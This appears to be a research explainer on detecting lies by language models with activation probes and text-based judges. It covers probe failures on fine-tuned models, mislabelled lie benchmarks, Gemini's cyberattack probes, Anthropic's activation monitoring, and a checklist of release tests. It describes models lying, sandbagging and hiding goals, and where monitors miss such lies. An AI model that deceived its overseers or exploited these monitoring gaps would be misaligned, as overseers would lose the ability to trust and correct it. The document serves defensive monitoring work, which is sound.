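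On these models, the instruction probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52 and the follow-up probe's from 0.81 to 0.65. Both probes had an AUROC of about 0.75, which shows some signal. But under the normal model of probe scores, a probe with that AUROC catches 9% of lies when it flags 1% of honest answers, for a balanced accuracy of 0.54. A looser threshold could raise balanced accuracy to 0.68, but the probe would then flag about a third of honest answers.

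The two probes probably failed for different reasons. Cooney also put the gender secret in the prompt of a Qwen model that had not been fine-tuned. The instruction probe was at chance there too, so it seems unable to detect this kind of lie. The follow-up probe reached 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning had weakened the signal that probe relies on.

Scores on trained lies are reliable only if the labels are correct, and a model fine-tuned to say something false may have come to believe it. Cooney therefore kept only responses whose written reasoning showed the hidden belief, and tested whether the belief affected unfamiliar tasks. In 78% of such cases, the version built on Qwen3.6-27B acted on the gender it had learned.

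Liars' Bench, a collection of prompted and trained lies by Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025), counts a response as a lie if it contradicts the belief the model consistently states when under no pressure. According to Cooney, both activation probes and classifiers based on output probabilities were near chance in many of its settings. Mislabelled responses may account for some of these results. In one setting, where a harmful framing is supposed to make Llama 3.3 70B deliberately give wrong answers, an automated check disagreed with 34% of the lie labels and 13% of the honest ones. If every disagreement was a labelling error, even a perfect detector would have a balanced accuracy of only 0.77 against these labels.

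The definition of a lie is open to dispute. EleutherAI cites a response that was labelled as a lie although it would mislead nobody. In it, the model says that Ankara is in Turkey, announces that it will give a deceptive answer, and then says that Ankara is in Luxembourg.

### What Google and Anthropic use

Google DeepMind runs activation probes in the public version of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report choosing the threshold that minimised a weighted average of the error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for flags on harmless questions about security. Attacks are rare, so a monitor that often interrupted ordinary users would be unacceptable.

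The hardest change of conditions was length. The probes learned from short prompts, while the long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Probe and how it combines token scores | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest value of a moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention-weighted averages over 10 tokens, highest value | 3.0% | 1.2% |

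Averaging fails because it dilutes the signal. If 100 tokens score 10 and the other 899,900 score 0, the average is 0.001. Taking the highest score makes false alarms more likely on longer texts. If one harmless token in a million exceeds the threshold, independently of the rest, a 1,000-token prompt triggers a flag 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time. The third probe, which is not linear, limits both problems. A truth probe that averages over a response could likewise dilute the signal from one false sentence in a long report.

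Kramár and colleagues also combined the probe with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used the probe for the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Gemini. The combination had a lower error rate than either one alone, though the error bars were wide. The probe by itself cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as Gemini.

Their success doesn't carry over directly to lie detection. A security expert can read a request and say whether it asks for an attack, but often nobody can tell from a response whether the model believed it. Labels for lies are therefore harder to get and check.

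Anthropic has also moved towards monitoring activations, partly because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a text-based monitor to read (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic's production monitors build on tools more complex than a linear probe, which translate internal activity into text. Lindsey writes that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

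The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

### One cheap signal among several

The main argument for a probe is that it can score every response with almost no extra computation, because the model has already computed the activations. In the worked example, if the operator lets the false-alarm rate rise to 5%, the probe flags 5,770 responses, including about 820 of the 1,000 lies. Suppose a slower second check then confirms 90% of the flagged lies and wrongly confirms 2% of the flagged honest responses. That leaves 837 flags, of which 738, or 88%, are correct, and the second check has run on fewer than 6% of all responses.

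This calculation assumes that the two checks' errors are independent. The second check also can't catch a lie that the probe missed. If the probe detects only 20% of lies on a new model, the two checks together find at most 200 lies, however good the second check is.

Probes can also work where there is no reasoning to read. In Cooney's tests, the instruction probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.84 on Llama 3.3 70B and 0.81 on Gemma 3 27B, which don't write out their reasoning before answering. A language model judge that read the full transcript, including any written reasoning, scored only 0.53 and 0.60 on these models. The judge did better than any probe on most of the recent reasoning models, scoring 0.95 or more. It also did best on the models trained to lie, at 0.82, although Cooney had selected those lies by reading the same reasoning that the judge saw.

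The contest also showed that text-based judges could often find a lie by answering the question themselves, which doesn't help when the lie concerns the model's own goals or information that only that model has had. A probe would be most valuable in those cases. EleutherAI's best entry without access to activations had an average AUROC of 0.926, and adding internal signals raised it only to 0.945. In one experiment, EleutherAI attached the same prewritten reply, a claim not to know the answer, to 60 questions that Gemma 3 27B could answer and 60 that it couldn't. Judges still separated the two groups with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76, apparently because models tend to be able to answer the same questions.

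Evidence from named models suggests not relying on a probe, because its performance can change sharply with the type of lie and with each model release. More flexible detectors haven't solved this. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to recognise lies. The models reached an AUROC of 0.95 on the types of lie used in training, but only 0.70 to 0.75 on new ones.

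The absence of a flag is also weak evidence that a model is honest. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, which it would always deny. The model denies it, and the probe doesn't flag the denial. If the probe catches 60% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, the chance of a hidden goal falls to about 4%. If it catches 20% of lies, with the same false alarm rate, the chance falls only to about 8%. Cooney therefore considers it plausible that current detectors can contribute to a wider audit, but not that they can support confident claims about what a model believes.

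### Acceptance tests for each release

1. Decide what the monitor should catch and what happens after a flag. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) recommends separate probes for specific threats over one universal detector. Then set the false-alarm rate from the time reviewers have. If they can read 1,500 flags per 100,000 responses and expect 600 to be right, the limit is 900 false flags, or 0.9%.

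2. Collect at least 10,000 honest responses from the new model, from the traffic it will actually handle, and set the threshold on whole responses. With 10,000, a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms will really give between about 0.8% and 1.2%. With 1,000, the range is roughly 0.5% to 1.7%. Report the rate separately for short and long responses and for each main type of task.

3. Score the new model in three ways: with the old probe and old threshold, with the old probe and a new threshold, and with a refitted probe and its own threshold. If the second is good enough, only the threshold had moved. Post-training can leave a probe intact for plain facts and weaken it for answers given under pressure, so score these separately.

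4. Use lies that the new model itself produced, and compare them with honest responses from the same model. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, tested a detector based on the text of responses. It caught 89% of sandbagging when the honest and dishonest examples came from different models, and 2% when they came from the same one. It had learned to recognise the model.

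5. Check by a separate route that the model holds the belief it contradicts, and have a person read a sample of the labels. A second review by Hopkins and colleagues changed about a quarter of theirs.

6. Include at least 300 lies of each type. At 60% detection, the standard error is then about 3 percentage points, compared with 7 for 50 lies. Keep at least one type out of training altogether.

7. Repeat the tests for compliance, likelihood and persona, and add true and false denials with similar wording. *Telling FIBS* (2026) gets these from models with one hidden goal each, by asking about that goal and about six others that the model doesn't have. Every reply is a denial, but only the first is a lie.

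8. Run a text-based judge on the same responses. Count the lies that the probe catches and the judge misses, with the total number of flags held constant. If there are hardly any, the probe may still save money as a first filter, but it adds no protection.

9. Fix the pass mark before seeing the results, and apply it to the worst type of lie instead of the average. For example, a team might require that the lower end of the 95% interval for detection is above 40% on every type. A probe that fails can still record scores for later investigation, but it should not decide which responses go unread.
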